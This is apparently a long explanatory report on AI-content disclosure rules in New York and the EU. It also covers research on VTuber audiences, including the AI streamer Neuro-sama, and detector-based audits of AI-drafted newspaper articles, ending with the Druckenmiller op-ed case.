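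The requirement of actual knowledge helps a company that bought a video from an agency and didn't know that the people in it were AI-generated. Croke Fairchild nonetheless advises advertisers to keep records, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in litigation. Audio advertisements are exempt, as are those that use AI only to translate a human performer into another language. Advertisements for films, television programmes and video games are exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work they promote. Newspapers and broadcasters aren't responsible under this section for the advertisements they carry.

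The audio exemption is odd from a listener's point of view. A television ad with a generated spokeswoman requires a notice, but a radio ad with the same synthetic voice does not, even though radio listeners have less to judge the voice by.

Under New York's synthetic performer law, the penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, far below the FTC's maximum. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the act doesn't expressly let private individuals sue, so enforcement will probably fall to the state's attorney general. According to the law firm Honigman, the act applies to advertisements that reach New York audiences, wherever the advertiser is based. Some of its limits are unclear. The act doesn't define "conspicuously" or prescribe any wording, and Kelley Drye's *NY “Synthetic Performer” Law Goes into Effect* (2026) lists questions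 advertisers were asking just before it took effect, including whether a synthetic figure in the background counts.

### Deep fakes in the EU

Article 50(4) of the AI Act applies, in advertising and elsewhere, to "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain who counts as a deployer. When employees make a video for their company, the company is the deployer, not the employees. A business that hires an advertising agency isn't a deployer if it takes no part in deciding whether and how the agency uses AI. Deployers outside the EU are covered if they can foresee that their content will circulate in the EU, and posting a deep fake on the open internet is enough.

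The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with final authority. National authorities will still rely on the guidelines, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its turnover, according to PPC Land.

The EU AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or ..." and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission breaks this definition into four criteria, and content must meet all four to count as a deep fake.

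*Resemblance* requires a high level of similarity, not an exact copy. The deployer is supposed to compare the content with its subject and consider how many of the subject's distinctive features it reproduces.

The Commission interprets *existing* more broadly than in ordinary English. A subject qualifies if it could plausibly exist or have existed, so a realistic portrait of an invented woman counts, while elephants driving cars and a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower clearly do not. The Commission's reason is that plausible inventions can deceive people too. That is true, but its interpretation leaves the word "existing" with very little effect, and a court might read the word more literally.

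The *persons, objects, places, entities or events* in the EU AI Act's definition of a deep fake cover most things a camera or microphone could record. Persons include replicas of real people, realistic invented personas, and individual characteristics such as a voice. Objects include merchandise, so an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is can be a deep fake.

Whether content creates a *false appearance* decides most cases in which a real author stands behind it. The Commission distinguishes authenticity (whether the source or making of the content is as presented) from truthfulness (whether its claims are correct). Content that falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful meets this condition. A cloned voice reading an accurate script is truthful but not authentic, so it is a deep fake if listeners would take it for a recording. The deployer need not intend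 to deceive. Content that would fool children or elderly people in the foreseeable audience may also qualify, even if the average viewer would see through it.

The same criterion allows the old defence of convention in EU law, because content isn't a deep fake if its foreseeable audience doesn't expect it to be authentic. AI-made background scenery in a film therefore normally doesn't count as one. The Commission doesn't extend this to fully generated actors or digital replicas of real ones, even though cinema audiences know that films are fiction. Minor edits, such as noise reduction, colour correction, cosmetic touches and removing a passer-by from the background, also don't make content a deep fake unless they change how people judge what they see.

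A deployer must disclose a deep fake by the time someone first sees or hears it, in a form people can perceive without a special tool. The software company's embedded machine-readable mark is therefore not enough. Deployers who don't sign the code of practice must show that their own methods are equally adequate, according to the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

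Deployers have a lighter duty for deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. They still have to disclose the deep fake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's examples include a film with a de-aged actor and an image that mocks a politician's decisions. It interprets "evidently" strictly, so anything that might leave the audience unsure needs the ordinary label. A work that is both informative and creative is treated as informative, so a nutritionist who had her cloned self give real dietary advice in a comic sketch would probably need the ordinary label. Some advertisements can count as creative works, but the Commission's guidelines exclude a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product only to show what it does.

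### Text that someone has checked

For text, the AI Act requires a deployer to disclose AI generation or manipulation only if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission interprets public interest widely, to include health, politics, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. Opinions count as information. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels or ordinary advertising copy, but it can cover copy that makes claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. Messages to a small private group and documents on a company's internal network don't count as published.

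Even text covered by the rule needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

For the review to count, one or more people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that somebody such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the spelling, having a policy on paper or getting another AI system to edit the draft is not enough. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

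Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Under the guidelines, readers should be able to easily find the name and contact details of the responsible person, function or organisation, for example in a website's legal information or a magazine's colophon. A self-published AI-generated book about climate change that no competent person has reviewed does not qualify for the exemption from disclosure, even though its seller would be easy to identify.

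Under the AI Act's exception, a publisher doesn't have to disclose that a model wrote every sentence of an article if someone competent has read the text and someone is answerable for it. The exception doesn't require them to have decided what the article claims. It therefore covers an expert who asks a model for 800 words on interest rates and checks the facts properly, as well as one who supplies the whole argument. Newspapers' own policies may treat the two differently.

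### One nutritionist, five ways of appearing

Suppose a cereal company pays a nutritionist to recommend its high-fibre cereal to people in New York and the EU. She eats it, has examined the evidence for the health claims and stands behind everything in the advertisement. She also discloses the payment clearly, as the Endorsement Guides require in any format where the audience might not expect her to be paid. The table shows what the rules require her or the company to disclose about AI. "Inferred" means the answer comes from applying the text to a case it doesn't directly address.

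| How she appears | US endorsement law | New York § 396-b | EU Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Her own cloned face and voice | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing, if viewers can recognise her (inferred) | Deep-fake label |
| (b) An invented, realistic presenter | Nothing about AI, but the presenter must not pose as a real expert or user (inferred) | Synthetic performer notice | Deep-fake label |
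| (c) A drawn avatar that she moves herself | Nothing (inferred) | Probably nothing (inferred) | Probably nothing (inferred) |
| (d) Herself on camera, reading an AI-drafted script | Nothing, since the opinion is hers | Nothing | Nothing (inferred) |
| (e) Her byline on an AI-drafted article that she checked | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing | Nothing, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |

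**(a) The cloned face.** The Guides don't discuss authorised replicas of an endorser. They appear to allow one here because the endorsement is hers, since she has used the cereal and approved the words. That inference would fail if the software made her noticeably slimmer, because in an advertisement for diet food that would be a misleading claim about the product. In New York she has to be recognisable, and the statute gives no test for someone known only to a few thousand followers. Showing her name on screen would help. The EU answer is the most certain, because the guidelines list a generated depiction of a celebrity influencer in an advertisement, and none of the four criteria limits the label to famous people.

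**(b) The invented presenter.** Under the Guides, an unfamiliar announcer who speaks for a company and claims no personal experience isn't an endorser, so a generated presenter could name the nutritionist and say she recommends the cereal. If the presenter instead claims to be a nutritionist who eats it every morning, the advertisement features an invented expert and customer, even if the real nutritionist agrees with the script. New York and the EU require a notice in both cases. Viewers wouldn't learn from either notice that a qualified person stands behind the advice, which is probably what they most want to know, so the nutritionist or the company would have to add that.

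**(c) The drawn avatar.** Here she talks in her own voice, as a VTuber does. Viewers don't mistake a cartoon for film of a real person, and the Commission's examples of content that isn't a deep fake include an AI-generated cartoon of a historical event. The answer could change if she also used AI to replace her voice with a stranger's realistic one, because listeners might take that voice for authentic even though the picture is plainly drawn. But the guidelines exempt AI voices for fictional characters when nobody is deceived about the narrator's identity, so the answer would depend on who listeners thought was talking.

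New York's definition covers figures made with any software, whether or not a real person is performing underneath. A flat cartoon hardly gives the impression of a human performer. But if an author used her own gestures to drive a lifelike digital woman, the figure would look like an unrecognisable human performer, and the advertisement would probably need the notice even though a person had performed every movement.

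**(d) The AI-drafted script.** This case is like that of the actor with the exercise machine, except that a model writes the script. The danger is that the model invents small details. If the draft has her say that she has eaten the cereal for ten years and she discovered it in March, she is making a false claim about her own experience. *FTC Staff Issues FAQs on the Fake Review Rule* (2024) reports that FTC staff have also cautioned businesses against supplying the text of an influencer's testimonial without a reasonable basis for it. Article 50(4) doesn't require a label on footage of a real person just because AI drafted her lines. Its text rule covers published text, which a spoken script doesn't seem to be. A transcript on her website would be published text, but it could be exempt if she reviewed it.

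**(e) The byline.** An article for the company about fibre and health is on a matter of public interest, and its health claims mean it can't be treated as ordinary advertising copy. She has the relevant knowledge to review it. If she publishes it on her own site, she can also hold editorial responsibility, provided that readers can find out how to contact her. If a magazine publishes it, the magazine will normally hold that responsibility. The exception would no longer apply if the magazine then had a model rewrite her paragraphs to shorten them and printed the result unread. Under the Guides, an advertisement can reword an endorser's message unless it presents the result as a direct quotation. It is uncertain whether a byline has that effect, but this matters little if she has read and approved the final text.

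### Reviewed faces and reviewed text

In cases (a) and (e), the nutritionist could check the same sentences against the same studies and accept the same responsibility for them. Even so, in the EU the article would carry no notice, while the video would need one because Article 50(4) has no exception for a deep fake that an editor has approved.

It makes sense that the AI Act's review exception covers text but not synthetic performances, because review can make advice correct but can't make a performance real. Viewers who believe they are watching a nutritionist talk are still mistaken after an expert has checked her script, whereas readers of a health article mostly want to know that somebody competent vouches for it. To that extent, the Act is consistent with a rule based on what audiences rely on. The exception fits opinion writing less well, because it lets a publisher present someone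 as the author of an argument when that person only confirmed that the model's facts were right.

The rules differ widely in how they treat company heads. In the Commission's view, a chief executive's avatar addressing employees is a deep fake and needs a label. An AI-drafted message of congratulation that the chief executive posted on the company's internal network would need neither a label nor review, because it would not count as published text. New York's law would not apply to either message, because neither is an advertisement. If the company used the avatar in a television commercial in New York, the chief executive's recognisable face would keep it outside the definition of a synthetic performer, but an invented employee in the same commercial would require the notice.

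A company in the EU would find it easier to label a video of its chief executive's avatar than to prove that everyone in the company knew the boss always appears as one. The company might argue that its staff know this, so the video doesn't falsely appear authentic to them. Under the guidelines, audience expectations are part of the test, and a deployer doesn't have to plan for every stranger who might later see an internal video. But the guidelines list the chief executive's avatar without an exception for audiences who already know about it, and new employees may not know.

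## What VTuber audiences know and expect

VTubers have performed behind drawn faces for large audiences since 2016, long enough for viewers to form firm expectations. EU law probably doesn't require VTubers to label a drawn avatar, so these expectations rest largely on custom. Researchers have asked fans in China, South Korea and the West about them, and several public disputes have tested them.

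### A drawn face and an unnamed performer

Most VTubers sit in front of a webcam while a program such as Live2D moves the layers of a drawing to follow their head, eyes and mouth. The drawing reveals less than a filmed face. Suan (2021), in *Performing Virtual YouTubers*, explains that the software often converts the performer's expression into a stock one from Japanese animation, such as arched eyes for a smile, and partly controls when the expression changes. Viewers therefore have to judge a performer's mood mostly from the voice, which some performers also alter.

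Fans call the performer the *nakanohito*, Japanese for "person inside". Performers usually keep their names and faces secret. Popular VTubers may even wear gloves on cooking streams, where the camera has to show their real hands.

Many of the best-known VTubers work for agencies, which hold auditions, supply the characters and own them. *More Kawaii than a Real-Person Live Streamer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that agencies ran 94 of the 100 most-followed VTubers on YouTube in January 2020. Some agencies have kept a character and given it to another performer. Most newcomers are independent, according to Pellicone's *Avatar, community, and lore*. Independent VTubers typically own their characters and can take them to another site.

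A new VTuber usually releases a short video that introduces the character as, say, a vampire or an alien. Viewers accept this as fiction. One of the people Lu and colleagues interviewed said that a human streamer who claimed to come from another dimension would seem fake, but that the same claim from a VTuber didn't bother them at all.

### What regular viewers say about the performer

Lu and colleagues interviewed 21 viewers in China for about an hour each between November 2019 and April 2020. They recruited 17 on the country's largest VTuber forum and the other four in a chat group for fans of animation, comics and games. All 21 had watched VTubers at least once a week for a year or more, and all but three were men. The viewers knew that there was a person behind the character, and one compared watching a VTuber to watching an actor in a mask.

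Most interviewees were curious about performers but said they had little interest in learning performers' identities, and they condemned fans who pried. The forum's first rule prohibited discussing those identities. Some interviewees thought such rules mainly protected the agencies, but most of the community supported them. Besides consideration for performers, some wanted to protect their own picture of the character, and one admitted that he might stop watching if the performer turned out to be less cute than the avatar.

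In the later study *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual*, Yin, Shen and Xiao (2025) tried to distinguish between what viewers get from the performer and what they get from the character. They interviewed 21 mostly Western viewers, who watched an average of nine hours of VTubers a week. All 21 gave the VTuber's personality as a main reason for watching, and they tended to credit it to the performer. They also got a sense of intimacy and authenticity from the performer. Performers rarely told stories from their own lives, but viewers found these stories more personal and important than the rest of the stream. The character offered an escape from everyday life, and between streams fans could draw it, joke about it and discuss its invented history. Several viewers said that an attractive design drew them in and the performer kept them watching.

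Performers freely mix their own lives with their characters'. One interviewee mentioned Pekora, a VTuber with a rabbit character, who tells stories about her mother and adds that her mother is part rabbit. Fans can enjoy the story as true and the rabbit part as invented. The convention defence works here because performer and audience both know which parts are made up. It doesn't cover details that could belong to either the performer or the character. If a performer told viewers she was ill and some sent money, they would be relying on the person, and her character would not excuse inventing the illness.

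*I Stan Alien Idols and Also the People Behind Them* (Ahn, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 24 fans of PLAVE, all women between 19 and 33. PLAVE is a South Korean pop group whose five members perform as aliens using full-body motion capture. Its agency forbids revealing who they are, but 21 of the fans knew details of the performers' looks and backgrounds, so anonymity in this fandom is more a courtesy than a secret. Eleven of the 21 had been shown this material by recommendation algorithms, seven had looked for it, and three had heard from friends.

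For fourteen of the fans, knowing about the real performers was part of enjoying the group. Some followed the performers' personal accounts or went to their separate concerts, and one said that she couldn't have understood a tearful broadcast without knowing about their earlier struggles. The other ten kept their distance from the real performers, including seven who already knew who they were. One of these seven lost interest when she found that the performers looked like typical men in their twenties. She was also unsettled when a member, in character, gave information that didn't match what she knew about him, and she wondered how much was an act. None of the fans came closer than this to accusing anyone of deceit, and she wouldn't have noticed the mismatch if she had respected the agency's ban.

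### When someone else takes over the character

Lu and colleagues asked their interviewees how they would feel if a new performer replaced the one behind their favourite VTuber. Most didn't think it would matter, as long as the streams stayed good. One compared a succession of performers to the stages of a person's life. But all 21 said they wouldn't accept a newcomer without confirming that the company had treated the original performer fairly. The researchers had brought up cases of mistreatment themselves, which may partly explain why everyone agreed.

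However, two incidents from the period fit the answers. In April 2019, four performers in a project called Game Club accused the company that ran it of overtime and sexual harassment. The company soon replaced all four, viewers boycotted, and the project closed. When a performer in another group, ReVdol, resigned for personal reasons, viewers mostly supported her choice.

Xuanye He's master's thesis on Chinese VTubers, *Virtuality and Vulnerability* (2023), describes less easy-going fans. They call the avatar the "skin" and the VTuber's personality and talent the "soul", and they have a saying that the skin attracts people while the soul makes them stay. After a scandal, some agencies have given the avatar to a new performer, but fans often can't bear the different voice and manner, and the character is usually abandoned. The thesis relies on cases and its author's own viewing, so it can't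 show how common this reaction is. But the interviewees were only imagining the loss of someone they watch several times a week, and people aren't always good at predicting how they will feel about that.

The best-documented dispute concerned Kizuna AI, the character who made VTubing popular. She was presented as an artificial intelligence but played by a person, and Activ8, the company that owned the character, did not confirm who that was. In May 2019 her channel began a series of comic videos in which she split into four identical copies. By the end of the series two of the copies had new voices, and a Chinese-speaking version appeared soon afterwards. The original voice was heard less often, and fans suspected that the company was phasing out the original performer.

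The channel on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, lost about 100,000 of its nearly one million subscribers in just over a week that August, as Morrissy (2019) reported in *Chinese Kizuna Ai Fans Revolt Amid Rumors*. The new voices were only part of the reason. The losses began when two videos showed the character with a pornographic facial expression, which many fans thought disrespectful. Suan, who followed the dispute on several sites, describes two grievances about the voices. Fans believed the company was pushing aside the performer whose work had built the character, and some who had paid for events felt cheated when one of the other performers appeared in place of the original "Ai-chan".

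Fans wanted a particular performer in the role of Kizuna AI, but they weren't demanding to see her face or learn her name. They had long guessed that she was a voice actress called Nozomi Kasuga, and they hadn't minded that Activ8 never confirmed it. The character's face mattered only because the copies shared it, so viewers could no longer tell from it who was performing. Around this time Kasuga started a channel on which she appeared as herself, and fans supported it, but Suan observes that it was clear she alone wasn't Kizuna AI.

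Activ8's chief executive, 大坂 (Osaka), defended the copies in a letter to fans, *致Kizuna AI粉丝们的一封信*. He argued that nobody has a single true self, that someone who is playful with children and formal in company is still the same person, and that the new Kizuna AIs were other selves in this sense. The comparison doesn't answer the complaint, because one person's playful and formal selves share a body and a life, while the new voices belonged to other women.

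The company's practical measures worked better. It put a # on the head of one copy and a * on another, gave them their own costumes, and finally redesigned them completely and moved them to a separate channel. In 2020 it set up a new company for Kizuna AI, which acknowledged Kasuga as the central performer and made her an adviser. Suan reports that the anger then died down. The # and the * disclosed which performer viewers were getting without naming anybody. An agency whose performers share a character could put such a mark on the poster before it sells tickets. But the marks couldn't settle the question of how Activ8 had treated Kasuga, which seems to have required the public acknowledgement.

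Fans kept asking. *Kizuna Ai Insists Her Voice Actor Was Never Changed in Recent Video* (Morrissy, 2021) describes Kizuna AI replying with mock fury, "There's no one behind me!" and adding that her voice had never changed. The new company had already named Kasuga, so few fans could have taken the first claim literally, and it was no more a lie than "Madam is not at home". But people seriously wanted to know about the voice, and the joking tone left them to guess whether the performer was assuring them or the character was being silly. A performer who wants viewers to believe such a statement should make it out of character, which doesn't require giving a name.

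### When viewers find out who it is

Performers sometimes reveal their identities by accident. Ahn and colleagues mention Oshiro Mashiro, whose face was reflected in a games console during a stream, and Filian, who revealed hers while searching for herself online. More often, other people seek out a performer's identity. Xuanye He explains that they trace performers through old artwork or photographs, and that some buy personal data from hackers. People have used this information to harass and threaten performers, and many VTubers have closed their accounts after a leak.

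VTubing is unusual because its customs impose a duty on the audience as well as on the author. Viewers accept that they won't know who is talking to them, and they police each other. Most blame the person who tries to uncover a performer's identity.

Some viewers are less forgiving when they learn about the person behind the character. According to one of Lu and colleagues' interviewees, a man who found a photograph of the performer behind a popular VTuber, Kagura Mea, was so disappointed that he never watched her again. Xuanye He reports that some VTubers had to quit only because fans learned that they were in a relationship. Like Kizuna AI's supporters, those fans cared who was behind the character, but their objection was much less justified. Viewers can fairly complain if they paid to see one performer and got another, but not if they only hoped that the performer was single, unless she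 had said that she was.

In 2022 a research centre at People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, warned that virtual performers could lead to deceptive advertising, because an attractive avatar may look nothing like the person using it. Xuanye He answers that VTubing never promises to show what the performer looks like. This is surely right for entertainment, since anyone can see that the face is a drawing.

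Impersonation is a more serious risk. One of Yin and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a criminal could copy a VTuber's avatar and exploit fans' trust in it. An anonymous performer can't use a passport to prove they are the real one. Fans would have to rely on the official account and a familiar voice, and software can now clone voices.

### Neuro-sama, who has no performer

Neuro-sama is an AI, unlike Kizuna AI, who only claimed to be one. A large language model generates her speech, an animated character appears to say it, and her developer, known as Vedal, is open about this. In the terms used for other cases, she has no performer, and Vedal is the answerable person.

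In *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 fans of the AI VTuber Neuro-sama, interviewed 12, and compared the messages in her live chat with those sent to two human VTubers. The fans knew she was software, but this did little to prevent affection, since 99% said they were fond of her. While 72% agreed that she was a technical project by excellent developers, 70% thought of her as a virtual friend and 69% as an "electronic daughter" who needed care. Only 45% saw her as a program to test and explore.

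The entertainment of talking to an AI had attracted them. Some 92% rated the fun between Neuro-sama and her community as important, and 90% said the same of the unpredictable atmosphere. 83% also saw a coherent and distinctive personality in her behaviour. One interviewee particularly liked that she has no *nakanohito*, because nobody behind the character could slip out of the role. Ye and colleagues conclude that for these fans, consistency has replaced human realness as the mark of authenticity.

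This seems to contradict what Yin and colleagues heard, that authenticity comes from the performer, but the two groups of viewers had chosen different things. Pekora's fans expect a person behind the avatar and enjoy glimpses of her, while Neuro-sama's fans don't expect one, and both groups were right about who was there.

Kizuna AI's fans reacted to new voices as a betrayal, whereas one long-standing fan of Neuro-sama welcomed upgrades to her intelligence, personality and voice as growth. Vedal's upgrades displaced nobody, and viewers could follow the work on his developer streams. Viewers can still care about fairness when there is no performer. During a birthday stream for Evil Neuro, a second AI character, many thought she had received less than she deserved, and some became devoted fans out of sympathy. Part of the anger over Kizuna AI may likewise have come from loyalty to a character.

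Among the fans who had paid, 81% did so to express affection for Neuro-sama and 77% to support Vedal and his work. They also paid to influence the streams. Ye and colleagues classified 85% of the paid messages in her streams as attempts to steer the conversation, while more than half of those sent to the human VTubers reacted to something. Viewers who pay to set the topic know that a model will respond and who receives the money.

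The study can't show how people would react to an AI streamer who passed for human, because everyone who answered had chosen to follow an acknowledged AI. It also doesn't suggest that an agency could put a model behind an existing VTuber without telling viewers. Yin and colleagues' interviewees valued a real person's stories most of all, and an invented childhood would mislead them about what they valued most.

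### Sponsors and secret names

A VTuber, like any anonymous reviewer, can disclose a sponsor without giving their own name. Viewers who hear "This company is paying me to play its game" learn what they need even if they don't know who is speaking. If the money goes to the VTuber's agency, the agency's interest is worth mentioning too. Viewers with a complaint can then go to the sponsor or the agency, which both have public names and addresses.

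The character can make a disclosure harder to recognize, though. Kagura Mea's persona is keen on money and constantly asks for gifts. Lu and colleagues found that her fans thought this cute and took it as part of the act, although some of the same viewers disliked human streamers who begged. If she announced a sponsor in character, they might well take it for another joke. Plain written text or a sentence or two out of character is safer.

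If a character says that some eye drops have helped her for a year, that has to be true of the performer, as in any endorsement. This is harder to check when several performers share a character. In July 2019 one of the new voices played Kizuna AI in a commercial for Santen, a Japanese company that makes eye medicines. If a script like that had included a personal experience, many viewers would have credited it to the original performer. Agencies with shared characters should either avoid such claims or make clear which performer is speaking.

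### People who only see a clip

All these studies describe enthusiasts. Lu and colleagues required a year of weekly viewing, and Yin and colleagues discarded two interviews with people who turned out not to watch regularly. Ahn and colleagues accepted only self-declared fans who had joined at least one live stream. Most respondents to the Neuro-sama survey came from fan groups or social media, and 77% watched her at least three times a week. The samples would therefore miss anyone who felt deceived by a VTuber and stopped watching, as well as people who watched briefly and never thought about the performer.

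Interviewees may also describe themselves as better behaved than they are. The viewers in China said they respected performers' privacy, but seven of the 24 PLAVE fans had searched for the people behind the avatars.

Evidence about beginners is limited. Seven of the PLAVE fans had never come across VTubers or virtual idols, and at first they couldn't tell whether the group were animated characters, AI creations or something else. Even some who had heard of VTubers assumed that PLAVE was entirely AI until they looked into it. These women learned that real people were behind the characters because they became fans, but others presumably scrolled on without finding out.

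That mistake is easy to make because people often first see VTubers in short clips. Among Neuro-sama's fans, 96% first found her through a video site's recommendations. A clip may leave out the introduction video, the forum rules and the channel description, where regular viewers learn what they are watching. Someone who first sees Neuro-sama in a clip could just as easily take her for a human performer, since she looks like any other VTuber. To find out how many people make either mistake, researchers would have to show such clips to people who don't follow VTubers and ask them who is talking.

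## How newspapers disclose AI-drafted text

A newspaper byline shows who signed an article but not who worded it. If AI drafted the text, readers find out only if the newspaper discloses it or somebody runs the article through detection software. Most of what researchers know about AI drafting in newspapers comes from that software.

### What the audits found

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% a mix of human and AI writing, about 9% in all.

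That average covers wide differences between newspapers, subjects and languages. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged 27.7% of weather stories but only 4.3% of stories about war and conflict. Boone Newsmedia had the highest share among the big owners, at 18.3%, while four other chains stayed below 2%. Pangram also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish. Some of the flagged articles may be machine translations of articles that people wrote, although a small check by the researchers suggested that Pangram classifies such translations as human-written.

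The researchers took 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, each from a different newspaper, and searched them by hand for a disclosure of AI use. Five had one, all of them environmental stories such as weather forecasts and air quality alerts. Ninety-one of the newspapers had no public policy on AI. Seven allowed it on conditions that included disclosure, and five of those seven articles complied. The other two newspapers prohibited AI-generated content, but each had published an article that Pangram flagged.

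With only 100 articles, the true disclosure rate could be from about 2% to 11%. Taking one article per paper also gives little weight to chains that publish a lot of AI text and label it. Pangram flagged 74% of the weather stories at papers owned by Advance Publications, and at least one of those papers, Oregon Live, prints a note under its AI-drafted forecasts. The disclosure rate across all AI-drafted articles could therefore be higher than 5%, though the researchers found no disclosures outside weather stories.

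The researchers also gathered the past work of ten reporters, nearly all veterans, who each had at least three flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost nothing these reporters wrote before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but 40% of what they published in 2025. None of them disclosed AI use to readers. The researchers picked these ten because of the flags, so the figures don't describe reporters in general. But the older articles are a useful control, since a reporter whose natural style caused false flags should have been flagged in those too.

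In the study's best-known result, Pangram flagged 4.6% of the opinion articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the flagged writers were occasional guests, particularly politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for well-known staff columnists was under 0.5%. About 87% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, and Pangram can't tell whether the writer of a mixed piece had AI tidy a full draft or expand a brief outline.

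A year later, Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reported a similar check by the news site Semafor. Of 310 guest articles that the same three papers had published over the previous month, Pangram rated ten as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI. The combined share of 16% does not show a rise from the earlier 4.6%, because Semafor counted only guests and the earlier figure includes staff columnists.

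### What a flag can and can't prove

A detector estimates from patterns in the wording whether a person or an AI model is more likely to have written a text. It doesn't check the text against a record of what models have produced. The most important measure of its reliability is the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags.

Pangram reports low false positive rates. Russell and colleagues cite a post on the company's blog that puts the rate for news articles at 0.001%, or one in 100,000, while a spokesperson gave Semafor a general figure of one in 10,000. The company has an interest in low figures. *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes its partnerships with the newsletter platform Substack and the ratings company NewsGuard, and $9 million of new investment in July. Pangram's two founders, Max Spero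 and Bradley Emi, also helped write the newspaper study.

Researchers without that interest have mostly confirmed that false positives are rare. Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared several detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* and found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a later version of Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which the researchers expected no AI text. Pangram is more likely to miss AI text than to flag human text by mistake, and the same version caught only 71% of a set of AI-generated texts in languages other than English.

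The "mixed" label deserves less confidence than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested Pangram on essays submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT existed. Pangram wrongly labelled at least one essay "AI" for 0.3% of applicants, who each submitted about five, and the false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels were counted as well. This could have been a serious problem for the newspaper study, because most of its flagged opinion articles are mixed. But Pangram flagged only 0.1% of the study's opinion articles from 2022, with mixed articles included, when few guest writers can have been using a language model. Even if every one of those flags was wrong, that error rate is far too low to explain the 3.4% flagged in 2025.

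Using a detector to accuse one writer is riskier than using it to estimate how much text AI drafted. Suppose a newspaper screens 10,000 guest columns, of which AI drafted 100, and the detector catches all 100. With a false positive rate of one in 10,000, it would also flag about one innocent writer. At 0.5%, it would flag about 50, so a third of the accused would be innocent. Even at the lower rate, the risk to each person grows with repeated tests. Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, reports a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. If colleges screened everything students handed in over four years, perhaps 500 to 1,000 pieces each, a rate of one in 10,000 would lead to false accusations against 5 to 10% of students.

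Requarth, who teaches at New York University, first argued that detectors were good only for studying large groups. After speaking to independent computer scientists, he published a correction accepting that the detector Pangram is accurate even on short text, if a major model generated all of it. He still has doubts about how well it works in real-world use, where writers edit, paraphrase and combine text, and where people may be picking up the habits of AI prose from reading so much of it.

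Several accusations against newspaper contributors are disputed in this way. The newspaper study had listed three op-eds (opinion articles by outside contributors) in The Wall Street Journal as AI-generated, and the Journal's James Taranto ran them through Pangram's website. According to Requarth, one now came out as entirely human, one as 44% AI and one as entirely AI. The first writer told Taranto that he had used ChatGPT to check grammar without pasting its output into his drafts. The second said he didn't use AI at all, and the third said she had sometimes pasted in text that AI had edited. Testing the published text can't establish whether these accounts are accurate.

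The surrounding text can also change a result. In November 2026 the French-English study *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* found that Pangram moved some sentences from one category to another when only the text around them had changed. Pangram also rated a journal article 93% human although it openly contained many passages by ChatGPT, some of them inside segments it had marked as human with high confidence. The researchers tested only a few documents, so they make no claim about the general error rate. But an editor who wants to know about one paragraph can't rely on the score for the whole page.

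A detector can estimate whether a person or an AI drafted the wording, but even a correct flag doesn't show who decided what the article would argue, which is the most important question. One contributor whose essay Pangram rated 100% AI told Semafor that the thinking was his, that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, and that the paper's editors had then worked through several rounds of changes. His account could be accurate even if the flag is also right. A columnist who takes an argument from a chatbot and rewrites it in their own words will probably pass as human.

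That contributor, whose first language isn't English, also cited evidence that detectors are biased against people like him. Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero, their main detector, for this bias and found no difference in false positives between international and domestic applicants. Earlier detectors had a worse record, according to Requarth, and an editor who uses the first free tool they find may be using one of those.

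### The Druckenmiller op-ed

On Monday 24 August 2026 The Wall Street Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak", an op-ed by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. It criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening in the bond market to hold down yields on government debt. The two had worked together under the financier George Soros, and journalists often describe Druckenmiller as Bessent's mentor, so the criticism was newsworthy. Readers soon noticed sentences such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management" and posted results from the AI detector Pangram, which rated the text 100% AI.

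The next day a reporter from the Washington news outlet NOTUS asked Druckenmiller about it. *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* quotes him as replying "of course I used AI" and saying he wrote everything with it "for the same reason I use a calculator when I do math problems". He denied that AI had written the whole thing and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He didn't see why any of this was relevant because, he said, "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

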